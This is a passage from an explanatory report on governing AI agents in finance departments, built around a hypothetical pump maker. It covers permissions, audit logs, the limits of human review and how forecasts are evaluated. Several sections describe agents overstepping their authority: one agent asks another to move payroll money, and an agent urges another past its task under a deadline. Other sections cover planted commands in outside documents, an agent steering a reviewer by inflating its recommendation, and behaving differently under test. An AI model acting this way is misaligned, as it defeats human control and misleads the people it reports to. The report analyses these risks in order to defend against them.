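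Filters can catch some of these commands, and permissions limit the damage from the rest. The pump maker uses one agent to read outside documents and enter the customer, product, quantity and date in a form. That agent has no access to the forecast, and the forecasting agent receives only the form. The form has no field for a hidden command to publish a forecast, but it can still contain a false quantity, so a person checks unusually large entries. Coveney and Melnychuk describe a manufacturer whose agents feed competitors' earnings calls directly into forecasting models. That company is harder to protect because the forecasting models use the outside text itself.

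Agents can also gain authority that nobody gave them by passing work to each other. Suppose the pump maker adds a treasury agent that may move money between the company's own accounts. The forecasting agent lacks this permission, but it asks the treasury agent to move $5 million that looks spare out of the payroll account. The treasury system receives a valid request from an authorised agent, so it moves the money.

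The software should instead check the whole chain of requests and allow the transfer only if the agent that made the first request also had the right to make the transfer. Fortune describes similar requirements for shopping agents, including a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task, and a check before each action. Payment systems have begun to combine these features, but a finance department that connects agents from several vendors may have to build the link itself.

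Approval from another agent should never count as a person's approval. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. In one case, an agent paused over an action outside its task, and another agent signaled it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

### What the log has to answer

After something goes wrong, the company has to find out what happened from its records. Iscan wants a log of every consequential action to answer four questions. For the pump maker's April forecast, the answers would be:

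| Question | Answer | Where the company finds it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Added $6 million to each of six quarters and published the forecast | Planning system |
| Why? | Orders were 3% above forecast, and the model treated the increase as lasting growth | Input data, model version and settings |
| On whose authority? | A rule that let the agent publish changes under 5% | Register entry, with the name of whoever approved the rule |
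| With what effect? | Purchasing ordered $2.4 million of materials, staffing booked 15 temporary workers, and the distributor's credit limit rose | Purchasing, staffing and credit systems |

Accountants can't answer the last question from the agent's log, because the agent never sees the purchase orders. The pump maker therefore gives each published forecast a number, which the other systems attach to every order or booking that results from that forecast. An accountant who finds too much steel in July can then trace it to April's forecast.

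An agent's explanation of a figure is also language model output and may not describe how the agent actually reached that figure. COSO recommends keeping the prompts, inputs, outputs, sources and model version, which an analyst can check the explanation against. The log has to include the original output because running the same inputs again may not reproduce it exactly.

Iscan accepts either a person or a defined policy as the source of authority. A policy should still have a person's name beside it, or an investigation will find only that the rule allowed the purchase. In the FP&A Trends Group paper, Glen Wedel of EY Canada also wants the record to include overrides. If a planner changes the agent's figure, the log should show both numbers and the planner's reason.

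The agent may add entries to the log but must not be able to edit or delete them. Recording every data refresh in full would make the log expensive to keep and hard to read, and COSO advises matching the documentation to the significance of the action. The pump maker keeps the complete record for published forecasts and budget moves, and a single line for each routine refresh. Iscan recommends asking vendors for a decision log before buying. A buyer could test the log by entering an early order in the vendor's demonstration system and asking the vendor to trace the steel.

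## Whether human reviewers really decide

Under the pump maker's new rules, the agent cannot publish a forecast, and the log records who approved each one. Suppose another distributor orders early to beat a price rise. The agent submits a draft that adds $6 million of revenue to every quarter and attributes it to strong demand. The figures in the draft agree with each other, and the head of FP&A has a dozen other approvals to finish before a noon meeting, so they approve it. Purchasing then orders the steel, and the company is in the same position as in April, although the log now shows that a person approved the forecast.

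### What a real review needs

A reviewer who approves an agent's draft is really deciding only if they could have reached a different answer and acted on it. To do that, they need information that did not come through the agent, which rules out the agent's own commentary, however well it reads. The head of FP&A can compare the draft with the order system, but the agent took its figures from there, so the comparison only confirms that the agent copied them correctly. The salesperson who knows about the price rise is an independent source.

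The reviewer also needs time, competence and the authority to refuse. Ten minutes is plenty, but only for someone who knows how distributors behave before a price rise. The head of FP&A has no authority to refuse if the software publishes the draft at noon whether or not they approve it.

Finally, refusing a forecast must not be worse for the reviewer than approving it. A reviewer who holds up a forecast that turns out to be right takes the blame alone, but if they approve a wrong one, they share the blame with the agent, the vendor and everyone else who saw the figures.

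In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) want financial firms to produce evidence that such reviews happen. Under their draft scheme, a firm states how autonomous each agent is, and the statement fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". By that test, the pump maker's agent could still be making the decisions, whatever its permission in the register. The draft does not specify which log patterns distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. External auditors have their own tests of whether a manager's review counts as a control.

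### How many errors reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

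Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for the automated check. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes could not damage their own projects, so they were probably less careful than a treasurer releasing a real payment. But the low stakes do not explain why the rate fell during a session. If reviewers in finance were this inattentive, the break-even loss for reviewing a budget move would rise from about $6,000 (assuming a 60% catch rate) to nearly $28,000. Review would be harder to justify on cost, even though the moves would be no safer.

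Reviewers who read more closely also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials of scientific peer review that counted how many known errors reviewers found. In one trial, 203 reviewers caught an average of only about three of the ten major errors, and more than two-thirds overlooked that the conclusions did not follow from the results. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. The pump maker's problem was much like an unsupported conclusion, since the April orders were real but did not justify six quarters of growth.

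Human reviewers don't always see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a request to run an ordinary-looking setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

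The prompt "Publish forecast version 14?" has the same defect. The pump maker's approval screen should instead show the head of FP&A that publishing the forecast will order $2.4 million of steel and motors, book 15 temporary workers and raise a distributor's credit limit by $4 million.

Showing reviewers more detail about an AI's advice may not help them tell when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants with the richest display trusted the advice more than those with the plainest, whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

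Across all the displays, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Someone who always accepted the advice would have been right 75% of the time, while the participants were right at most 64% of the time. A high override rate is therefore not evidence of good review either.

### How approval habits change with practice

Reviewers tend to approve more as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. Between their earlier and later reviews, the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers may have become less careful, but the approval rate would also rise if the code improved or if reviewers learned which changes were safe.

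Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions on its coding agent, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction anyway.

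Other records of coding work also show active users. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected real sessions with coding agents, users interrupted the agent or objected to its response on about half of their prompts. They were looking at results they had asked for and wanted to use, which is very different from answering dozens of permission requests in a day. A survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. Reviewer fatigue is a plausible link, but the survey cannot show which caused which.

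Nearly all of this concerns software, which accounts for almost half of the agent actions Anthropic examined on its public service. Finance makes up no more than a few per cent. The Decoder described the contrast in its headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A programmer can run the code and see within seconds whether it works, while the pump maker has to wait until July to see whether its forecast was right.

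Anthropic expects that trust in agents may grow more slowly in finance, where checking their output can take significant effort. But that effort could also lead reviewers to approve output without checking it. Approving is easier, and when an error surfaces months later, the reviewer gets little feedback that would break the habit. Watching the agent and stepping in when needed, as experienced programmers do, would also be of little use with a forecast that looks normal until the quarter ends.

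### When managers overrule a forecast

Planners reviewed computer forecasts long before AI agents existed, and many planners made too many changes. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies, where planners could adjust a statistical forecast before the company used it. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

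*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the same research, reports the size of these effects. Outside the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. If the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been over 20 points. The article attributes the harm to optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing.

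The size of a change matters because planners have to answer for large changes that go wrong, so they usually have good information when they make one. They often made small changes to show that they were doing their job. The retailer was a special case because its planners raised the forecast to decide how much stock to hold and still called the result a forecast. Their upward adjustments increased the average error against actual sales from 32% to 65%.

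The figure of 60,000 overstates the amount of evidence on manufacturers. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper from the project, lists about 66,000 forecasts, roughly 55,700 of them from the retailer. The findings on the other three companies therefore rest on about 10,300 forecasts. All of them were for one period ahead, so they provide little evidence about adjustments to the later quarters of a rolling forecast.

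The article quotes forecasters who attributed a rise in sales to customers stocking up before a price increase, then found another reason why the same customers had not done so the year before. Fildes and Goodwin use this example to show how easily people explain random movements, but the stocking-up explanation is true at the pump maker.

A reviewer therefore needs evidence, such as the distributor's email or sales figures, as well as a plausible explanation. In a survey of 149 forecasters for the same project, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies studied did so effectively.

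Newer research also finds that people add the most when they know something the system doesn't. *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, a 2026 study, let participants change the orders that a language model recommended, and their changes often spiked right after a jump in demand. For a blazer with seasonal sales, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. The study concludes that people add value through such judgement about context.

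### When advice changes the forecaster

In a 2025 experiment published by Harvard Business Review, more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the chipmaker, and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock with colleagues in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and overconfident, and its forecasts were less accurate than the discussion group's, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), an article on the news site Dataconomy.

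The experiment compares ChatGPT with colleagues, so it can't separate harm from the AI from the benefit of hearing other people's doubts. Everyone also forecast the same share, Nvidia, so their accuracy was partly luck. The optimists would have been more accurate if the price had risen sharply that month. The overconfidence is more worrying for a finance department, because a manager who feels surer after consulting an agent is less likely to check with the sales team.

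Some evidence suggests why a language model might push forecasts upwards. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extend recent trends in share prices too far, overestimate returns and give forecast ranges that are too narrow. A manager already impressed by a rising chart therefore gets advice with the same bias.

But people do not always follow an AI. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 participants chose a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and then made a final choice. Each extra 10 points of distance between the first choice and the recommendation went with about 9 extra points between the final choice and the recommendation. A written rationale from the AI made no detectable difference. People have a good reason to keep their own choice of pension portfolio, though, because it depends on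 their taste for risk. A revenue forecast has a correct answer that nobody knows yet, and the agent may seem better placed to find it.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

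The most important factor was whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, but when the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. In one set of experiments, the AI classified bird photographs correctly 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 55% and the combination only 69%. The paper suggests that people who are weak at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the AI.

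Most of those experiments used older types of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from far fewer results, because only 171 included the AI working alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. The experiments varied too much for the average to predict what will happen in any particular finance department.

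Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although this is a correlation across studies. The finding fits the pump maker's case well, since the agent would probably project thousands of order lines better than the head of FP&A, but only the sales team knows why a distributor ordered early.

A company can have a person review a forecast for accountability as well as accuracy. It needs someone who can answer to the board for the decision, and it may accept a slightly worse forecast to have that. It should then acknowledge that the reviewer is there for accountability, and not assume that the reviewer also makes the forecast better.

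### How an agent can steer a choice it does not make

So far the reviewer has had a single proposal to accept or reject. A chief financial officer more often chooses between scenarios, and whoever prepares them has a good deal of influence over the result. In September, the pump maker needs another $4 million of cash by the end of the year to stay within the terms of a loan. The chief financial officer asks the agent for options and receives three:

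| Scenario | Cash by December | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow for six months at 8% a year (recommended) | $4 million | $160,000 in interest |
| Pay suppliers 30 days late | $4 million | $240,000 in late fees |
| Cancel the autumn advertising | $4 million | About $1.5 million of profit next year |

The chief financial officer reads all three, asks sensible questions and chooses the loan. This review meets every condition for a real one except independent information. But the factory still holds $4.8 million of surplus steel and motors from the false forecast. If purchasing used up that stock and ordered $4 million less, the company would have the cash it needs at almost no cost.

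The agent left this scenario out because its planning model treats purchases as a fixed 40 cents per dollar of forecast revenue, so no scenario can change them. Nothing on the screen shows that a cheaper option is missing, and the log will record that a person considered three options and chose the best.

The order of items can also affect how carefully people review them. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in forecast review meetings adjust more of the early items, then tire and accept the later ones with little scrutiny. That is one person's impression, but it fits with the testers who caught fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up. If an agent always listed its largest assumption last, reviewers would pay the least attention to the item that most needs checking.

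A default has even more influence if it takes effect without an answer. If the loan goes ahead unless someone objects by Friday, it can go ahead just because everyone was busy that week. The reason given in the commentary, "Borrowing protects supplier relationships and growth", is true of the three options shown, but it makes the choice sound settled before the chief financial officer has asked about the stock.

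Coding agents already frame choices this way. Anthropic found that the most common reason its agent stopped work on its own, at 35%, was to let the user choose between approaches it had proposed. Asking is better than guessing, but the user still starts from the options the agent listed.

Even a sceptical reviewer can be easy to steer if the scepticism is predictable. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who wants to move someone's final estimate to a target. Suppose the reviewer averages their own estimate *m* with the recommendation, giving the recommendation a weight *w*. To reach a target *r*, the adviser should recommend

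*m* + (*r* − *m*) / *w*.

If the chief financial officer expects revenue of $200 million and gives the agent's figure a weight of 60%, an agent aiming for a final forecast of $206 million should recommend $210 million. The chief financial officer cuts $4 million, believes the review has worked, and arrives at the agent's target. Sales managers do the same thing when they pad a budget request because they expect a cut. An agent might learn this tactic without anyone intending it if its developer rewards it when the final figure is the one a division wants.

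To make the list of options easier to challenge, the pump maker can have its chief financial officer write down two or three options of their own before opening the agent's scenarios. It can also require the agent to list which quantities it held fixed, and have someone from operations check that list. Anyone who had seen the steel would notice an assumption like "purchases fixed at 40% of revenue".

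### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest remedy is for reviewers to write down their own forecast before seeing the agent's. They can then compare the two, and a large gap is a good reason to investigate. But the participants in the Nvidia experiment did this, and ChatGPT still made them more optimistic. Liu and Sinchaisri also collected initial forecasts in a forecasting game with 69 participants. After seeing recommendations from two AI sources, participants gave their own judgement only about a third of the weight.

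The pension participants also chose first, and they barely changed their choices afterward. None of the three experiments compares people who answered first with people who didn't, so they can't show how much answering first helps. It does leave a record, and if the head of FP&A's first estimate is always within 1% of the agent's figure, the company should ask why.

A company could require each draft to include the strongest argument against it. For the pump maker, that might be "distributors may be buying early, in which case third-quarter revenue will fall". There is little direct evidence on whether this helps, because experiments more often test explanations of the advice than objections to it. The results on explanations conflict too. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference, while Vaccaro and colleagues now find that they are associated with larger gains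 over people working alone.

The pump maker should get its objections from someone in sales rather than from a second agent, which may make the same errors as the first. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose shared errors left the equivalent of about two independent votes.

The form also needs an "I don't know" option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice are less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. A screen with only "approve" and "reject" makes this reluctance worse. A third button, "not enough information", could hold the draft and send a question to the sales team.

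To test whether a review works, the company can occasionally seed the queue with a draft containing a known mistake and record whether the reviewer catches it, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. The seeded draft must not be able to reach purchasing, even if the reviewer approves it. The mistakes should resemble the ones the company worries about. A misplaced decimal point tests whether the reviewer is paying attention, and an order placed too early tests whether they look beyond the agent's data.

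A few planted errors can't measure one reviewer's catch rate precisely. If the head of FP&A catches 7 of 12 in a year, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 85%, so the pump maker should combine results from several reviewers. Hsu and colleagues want labour protections and safeguards against using such tests to punish people. They also list as an open question whether the tests predict how reviewers handle unusual cases in real work. Short courses for peer reviewers produced only modest improvements, so planted errors are a more reliable way to detect poor reviewing than training is to correct it.

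The remaining remedy is to ask for fewer, deeper reviews. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject only 3% of its permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with, so the gap does not prove that people review them better. But a plan shows the user the whole task while it is still easy to change.

At the pump maker, a head of FP&A with four hours a month for 120 approvals has two minutes for each. If spending limits handle 110 of them, that leaves 24 minutes for each of the other ten, long enough to phone the sales team.

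### Approving outputs or approving rules

Finance people disagree about what to do with the remaining approvals. Hopper's tiers of review send every material item to a person, and he sums up his position as "AI Recommends, but humans approve". He wants the most serious decisions to stay with someone the company can hold accountable.

Auditoria, which sells AI agents to finance departments, argues that people should approve the rules and handle only the exceptions. Its article *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes staff clicking "Yes" hundreds of times a day on transactions like those they approved the week before. Auditoria's chief executive, Rohit Gupta, says in CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditoria.AI Introduces Governed Autonomy for Enterprise Office of the CFO* (2026) that if a person has to validate the system on every invoice, the bottleneck only moves from doing the work to approving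 it. Auditoria has a commercial interest in this argument, because its software is worth more to customers who let it act alone.

The article's evidence also comes from a different kind of work. The platform covers FP&A, but the two customers in the article use it to process invoices, and one reports saving ten hours a week. The article also cites a KPMG report in which 33% of organisations that can produce AI audit evidence efficiently report significant improvement in reducing errors, against 6% of those that can't. This supports keeping good records, which Hopper wants too, but it doesn't show that companies make fewer mistakes when people stop approving outputs.

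The research on permission requests supports Auditoria's complaint. In Anthropic's test, people refused only six dangerous commands that the automated check had let through, so adding a person to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Many developers want something similar to what Auditoria proposes. In 59% of the survey responses about giving agents more autonomy, developers asked for limits on agents, visible actions or a way to undo those actions. One wanted to decide what the agent could touch "without having to supervise every action". Anthropic argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

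People can also be careless with rules. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version of Anthropic's coding agent had written their own rule for what it could run without asking, and many of those rules allowed practically any command. A bad rule can do more damage than a single bad approval because it lets through every mistake of the same kind. The pump maker's old rule, which let the agent publish changes under 5%, had this flaw. A person had approved the rule and the April forecast complied with it, so there was no exception for anyone to handle.

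The research on forecasts supports Hopper more. Planners improved forecasts most when they made large changes, and people helped with inventory when they knew something the model had missed. However, an exception rule sends them only the cases someone expected to be unusual. Hopper's rule would at least have put the April forecast in front of a person, although a person who had two minutes and only the agent's commentary to go on would probably have approved it.

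BlackLine, another finance software vendor, takes a position between the two. Its technology chief, Jeremy Ung, says in Frontier Enterprise's *Agentic AI autonomy raises audit risks, says BlackLine CTO* that a finance professional should make high-risk decisions, while an agent can run a routine purchase and escalate unfamiliar vendors or unusual prices. He also gives the example of an agent that adjusts customers' payment terms based on their credit risk. Iscan used the same kind of action as an example of what can go wrong without a person's knowledge of the customer. People who agree that a person should make high-risk decisions may therefore still disagree about which decisions are high-risk.

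The pump maker already uses both approaches. It applies rules to small budget moves, and a person approves every published forecast. The evidence provides no good reason to change that. Auditoria's article advises a team to move on from approvals when it notices itself "hitting 'Yes' every single time". An unbroken run of approvals could mean that the agent is reliable or that the reviewer has stopped reading. The company should plant a few errors to find out which before it removes the reviewer.

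## The evidence needed to raise or lower autonomy

Suppose the pump maker's new approval process runs smoothly for a while, and the head of FP&A asks to let the agent publish small updates on its own again, as long as they stay within 2% of the last forecast a person approved. Whoever decides needs evidence of how well this agent works on this company's data. The evidence should come in four stages, because a mistake costs the company more at each stage than at the one before.

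| Stage | What the agent does | What the approver can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past data | Forecasts periods whose results the company already has | Whether the agent can handle the company's data at all |
| Shadow running | Forecasts the real future, while the company records and scores the output but does not use it | How accurate the agent is when nobody knows the answer |
| Use with full review | Drafts the forecast, and a person approves every draft | What reviewers have to correct, and how often |
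| Limited autonomy | Completes a few kinds of action within limits, and staff check a sample afterwards | Whether the agent stays reliable when people look less often |

The pump maker skipped the first three stages when it originally let the agent publish. This time it should also write down the pass mark for each stage before it sees the results. COSO wants clear success criteria for every use of generative AI, and if the company sets them afterwards, it will be tempted to pick the ones the agent met.

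### Measuring the forecasts

Forecast error is the difference between the forecast and the actual result. Bias is the average error with the plus and minus signs kept, so it shows whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Here are six months of the pump maker's revenue, in millions of dollars, with three forecasts the company recorded a month ahead. The naive forecast repeats the previous month's revenue.

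| Month | Actual | Naive forecast | Agent's draft | Draft after managers' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 64 | 66 | 65 | 66 |
| February | 68 | 64 | 67 | 69 |
| March | 70 | 68 | 68 | 70 |
| April | 65 | 70 | 67 | 69 |
| May | 67 | 65 | 66 | 68 |
| June | 68 | 67 | 67 | 70 |
| **Average error** | | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| **Bias** | | −0.3 | −0.3 | +1.7 |

The average error is the sum of the six misses, ignoring whether they were high or low, divided by total revenue. The agent's misses come to $8 million on revenue of $402 million, or 2.0%. Repeating last month's figure is 96% accurate, so the 98% accuracy a vendor could advertise for the agent is less impressive than it sounds.

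Forecast value added is how much a step in the process reduces error compared with leaving that step out. The agent reduces error by 2.0 percentage points compared with the naive forecast, but the managers' edits then increase it by 0.5 points. The managers raised the draft every month, with the same optimism that Fildes and Goodwin found among supply-chain planners. Their March edit was exactly right, though, perhaps because someone knew about an order. Asking managers for evidence whenever they raise a draft would allow edits like the one in March and discourage the others.

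Beating the naive forecast is a low bar, so the approver should also compare the agent with the process it would replace, such as the old statistical model plus an analyst's corrections. If the agent only matches that process, the argument for it has to rest on speed or cost.

Interval coverage matters when the agent gives a range as well as a single figure. About 80% of actual results should fall inside the agent's 80% ranges. Suppose its range is $1.5 million on either side of each draft, and four of the six results, or 67%, fall inside. That may look like overconfidence, but a correct 80% range would contain four or fewer results in about a third of six-month periods. The width of the range matters too. A range from $30 million to $100 million would contain every result but would not help a treasurer decide how much cash to keep.

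All these figures are for one month ahead. The company should calculate them separately for each forecast horizon, because an agent can forecast next month very well and next year poorly. The rolling forecast covers six quarters, and the early order caused damage in the quarter after it arrived.

### When the model already knows the answer

The first stage, a test on past data, works well for a statistical model because an analyst can fit it to data up to a given date and then compare its forecasts with the results from later months. A language model is harder to test this way because its training text may include the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

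According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked a model to recall past values of economic and financial variables. For dates before the end of its training, the model often reproduced the values almost exactly, even when it was told to respect the historical date or when identifying details were hidden (masking). *Fake Date Tests* (2026) also raises the doubt that a model may be recalling outcomes rather than forecasting them when it makes macroeconomic forecasts for periods covered by its training.

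The pump maker's order book is private, but its quarterly results are public and may be in a model's training data. Training data can also improve a model's test results without including any of the company's figures. If an analyst asks the model to forecast 2022 costs using only information from 2021, its training data may still cover what happened to steel prices and interest rates in 2022. The test would then overstate how well the agent can forecast next year's costs, because it won't have that hindsight.

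Researchers have tried several remedies. One is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) examines the limits of using this method to filter remembered information out of financial forecasts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* proposes a way to diagnose the problem instead of removing it. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists, is more optimistic, arguing that researchers can manage leakage through model choice and study design.

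The simplest design for a finance department is to test the model only on months after its training ended, but this leaves little data. If training ended in March and the test takes place in December, the company has eight usable months. If the vendor then switches to a model trained up to September, only two remain. An older model would leave more usable months, but the company would be testing a different model from the one it plans to use.

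The company's own records can also introduce hindsight because accountants correct past figures, so the test needs the data as it stood on the day of each forecast. Staff who keep adjusting the agent until it passes a particular test have themselves fitted it to the answers.

A poor result on past data is therefore more informative than a good one, because an agent that does badly on periods that may be in its training data is unlikely to do better on new ones.

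The surest way to keep a model from relying on memorized answers is to test it on outcomes that are not yet known. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by evaluating language models in real time on nowcasting, which means estimating economic indicators before their official release. Shadow running gives a company the same protection.

### From shadow running to full review

In shadow running, the agent receives the live data at the same time as the planners and submits its forecast by the same deadline. The company dates, stores and locks the forecast. The planners should not see it until they have finished their own, so that the two forecasts stay independent. A model may also behave differently when its inputs suggest a test, so the setup should look the same to the agent as real use.

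The company should score the actions a forecast would trigger as well as its figures. It can feed each shadow forecast into a copy of the purchasing system and record what that system would have ordered. Had the pump maker done this in April, the copy would have listed $2.4 million in simulated orders for steel and motors. In July, an analyst could have spent an afternoon comparing that list with what the factory needed, and the company would have learned about the early orders.

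Full review can show how people react to the agent, which shadow running can't do because nobody acts on the agent's output. During full review, the company keeps both the agent's draft and the approved version. It counts every serious correction as a failure by the agent, even if the published forecast was fine, because the agent won't have that reviewer once it works alone. The company must also count errors found later, since reviewers miss many.

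A forecast becomes harder to score once managers act on it. Suppose the agent predicts a weak June, the sales director responds with a discount, and June turns out well. The forecast looks wrong, although it was right about what would have happened without the discount. The company should record major decisions that followed from a forecast and exclude the affected months when it calculates accuracy. Otherwise, the agent's most useful warnings may count as errors.

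### How little a clean year proves

If the head of FP&A says the agent has proved itself after 12 monthly forecasts without a failure, the approver needs to know what counts as a failure before agreeing. At the pump maker, a failure could be a forecast that misses actual revenue by more than 3%, or one that a planner with all the facts would have refused to publish.

If the agent fails with probability *p* each time, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

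*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

A year of 12 monthly forecasts without a failure rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 22%, or more than one bad forecast every five months. An agent that fails in one month out of ten, which most finance departments would find unacceptable, still has a 28% chance of getting through the year without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Time at one forecast a month |
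|---|---|---|
| Above 22% | 12 | 1 year |
| Above 5% | 59 | Almost 5 years |
| Above 1% | 299 | Almost 25 years |

To show a failure rate below 1%, the company needs 299 cases if none fail and 473 if one does.

Counting lines instead of forecasts doesn't solve this problem, because the lines share assumptions and data. If each of the pump maker's forecasts has 4,000 lines, one for each combination of product and region, a single month still doesn't provide thousands of independent cases. When the agent mistook the early order for growth, the mistaken growth rate raised every line that depended on it.

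A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If the errors in any two lines have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* lines contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 4,000 lines and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is about 10. Adding more lines hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is also 10. Consecutive forecasts overlap as well. The January and February forecasts both cover the third quarter, so one surprise in that quarter makes both of them wrong.

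Even 299 independent cases would be evidence only about the conditions in which they occurred. If a severe downturn comes about once every ten years, a one-year trial has roughly a 90% chance of missing it. The trial could also miss a price rise or the loss of a large customer. The company can test the agent on invented cases of these events, and COSO suggests periodic tests on hypothetical as well as historical data. Such tests can reveal a weakness but can't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how closely the invented cases resemble the next crisis.

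The pump maker will never have 299 monthly forecasts from the same agent, so its decision on the 2% permission must depend mainly on the cost of a failure. With parts at 40 cents per dollar of revenue, a forecast that is 2% too high in one quarter would lead the company to order about $1.6 million of excess parts. A year without failures is not nearly enough evidence for the permission unless a buyer confirms those orders. But the agent makes 40 budget moves a month, so it could reach 299 of them in less than eight months, provided the moves don't all depend on the same assumption.

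### What public benchmarks add

Benchmarks provide many more cases than one company can collect, and they are useful for deciding whether to start a trial. Their results are more relevant to a company's own forecasts when the benchmark task is more similar to the company's.

The best results for AI come from forecasting public events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by only 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The result depended on picking good bots, since a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind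 the professionals.

Some Metaculus questions are similar to a planning team's work, such as the spring round's question about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. But bots can read extensive news coverage of Tesla, while the pump maker's distributors get almost none. The result is good evidence that AI can weigh public information about as well as skilled people, which would help forecast exchange rates or steel prices, but it is much weaker evidence that it can forecast orders.

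ForecastBench, another benchmark, shows how much public information can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On some questions, the benchmark gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested up to 11 August did worse than the price they received. After allowing for the number of tests, none clearly beat it. An AI system and the median superforecaster came closest to doing so.

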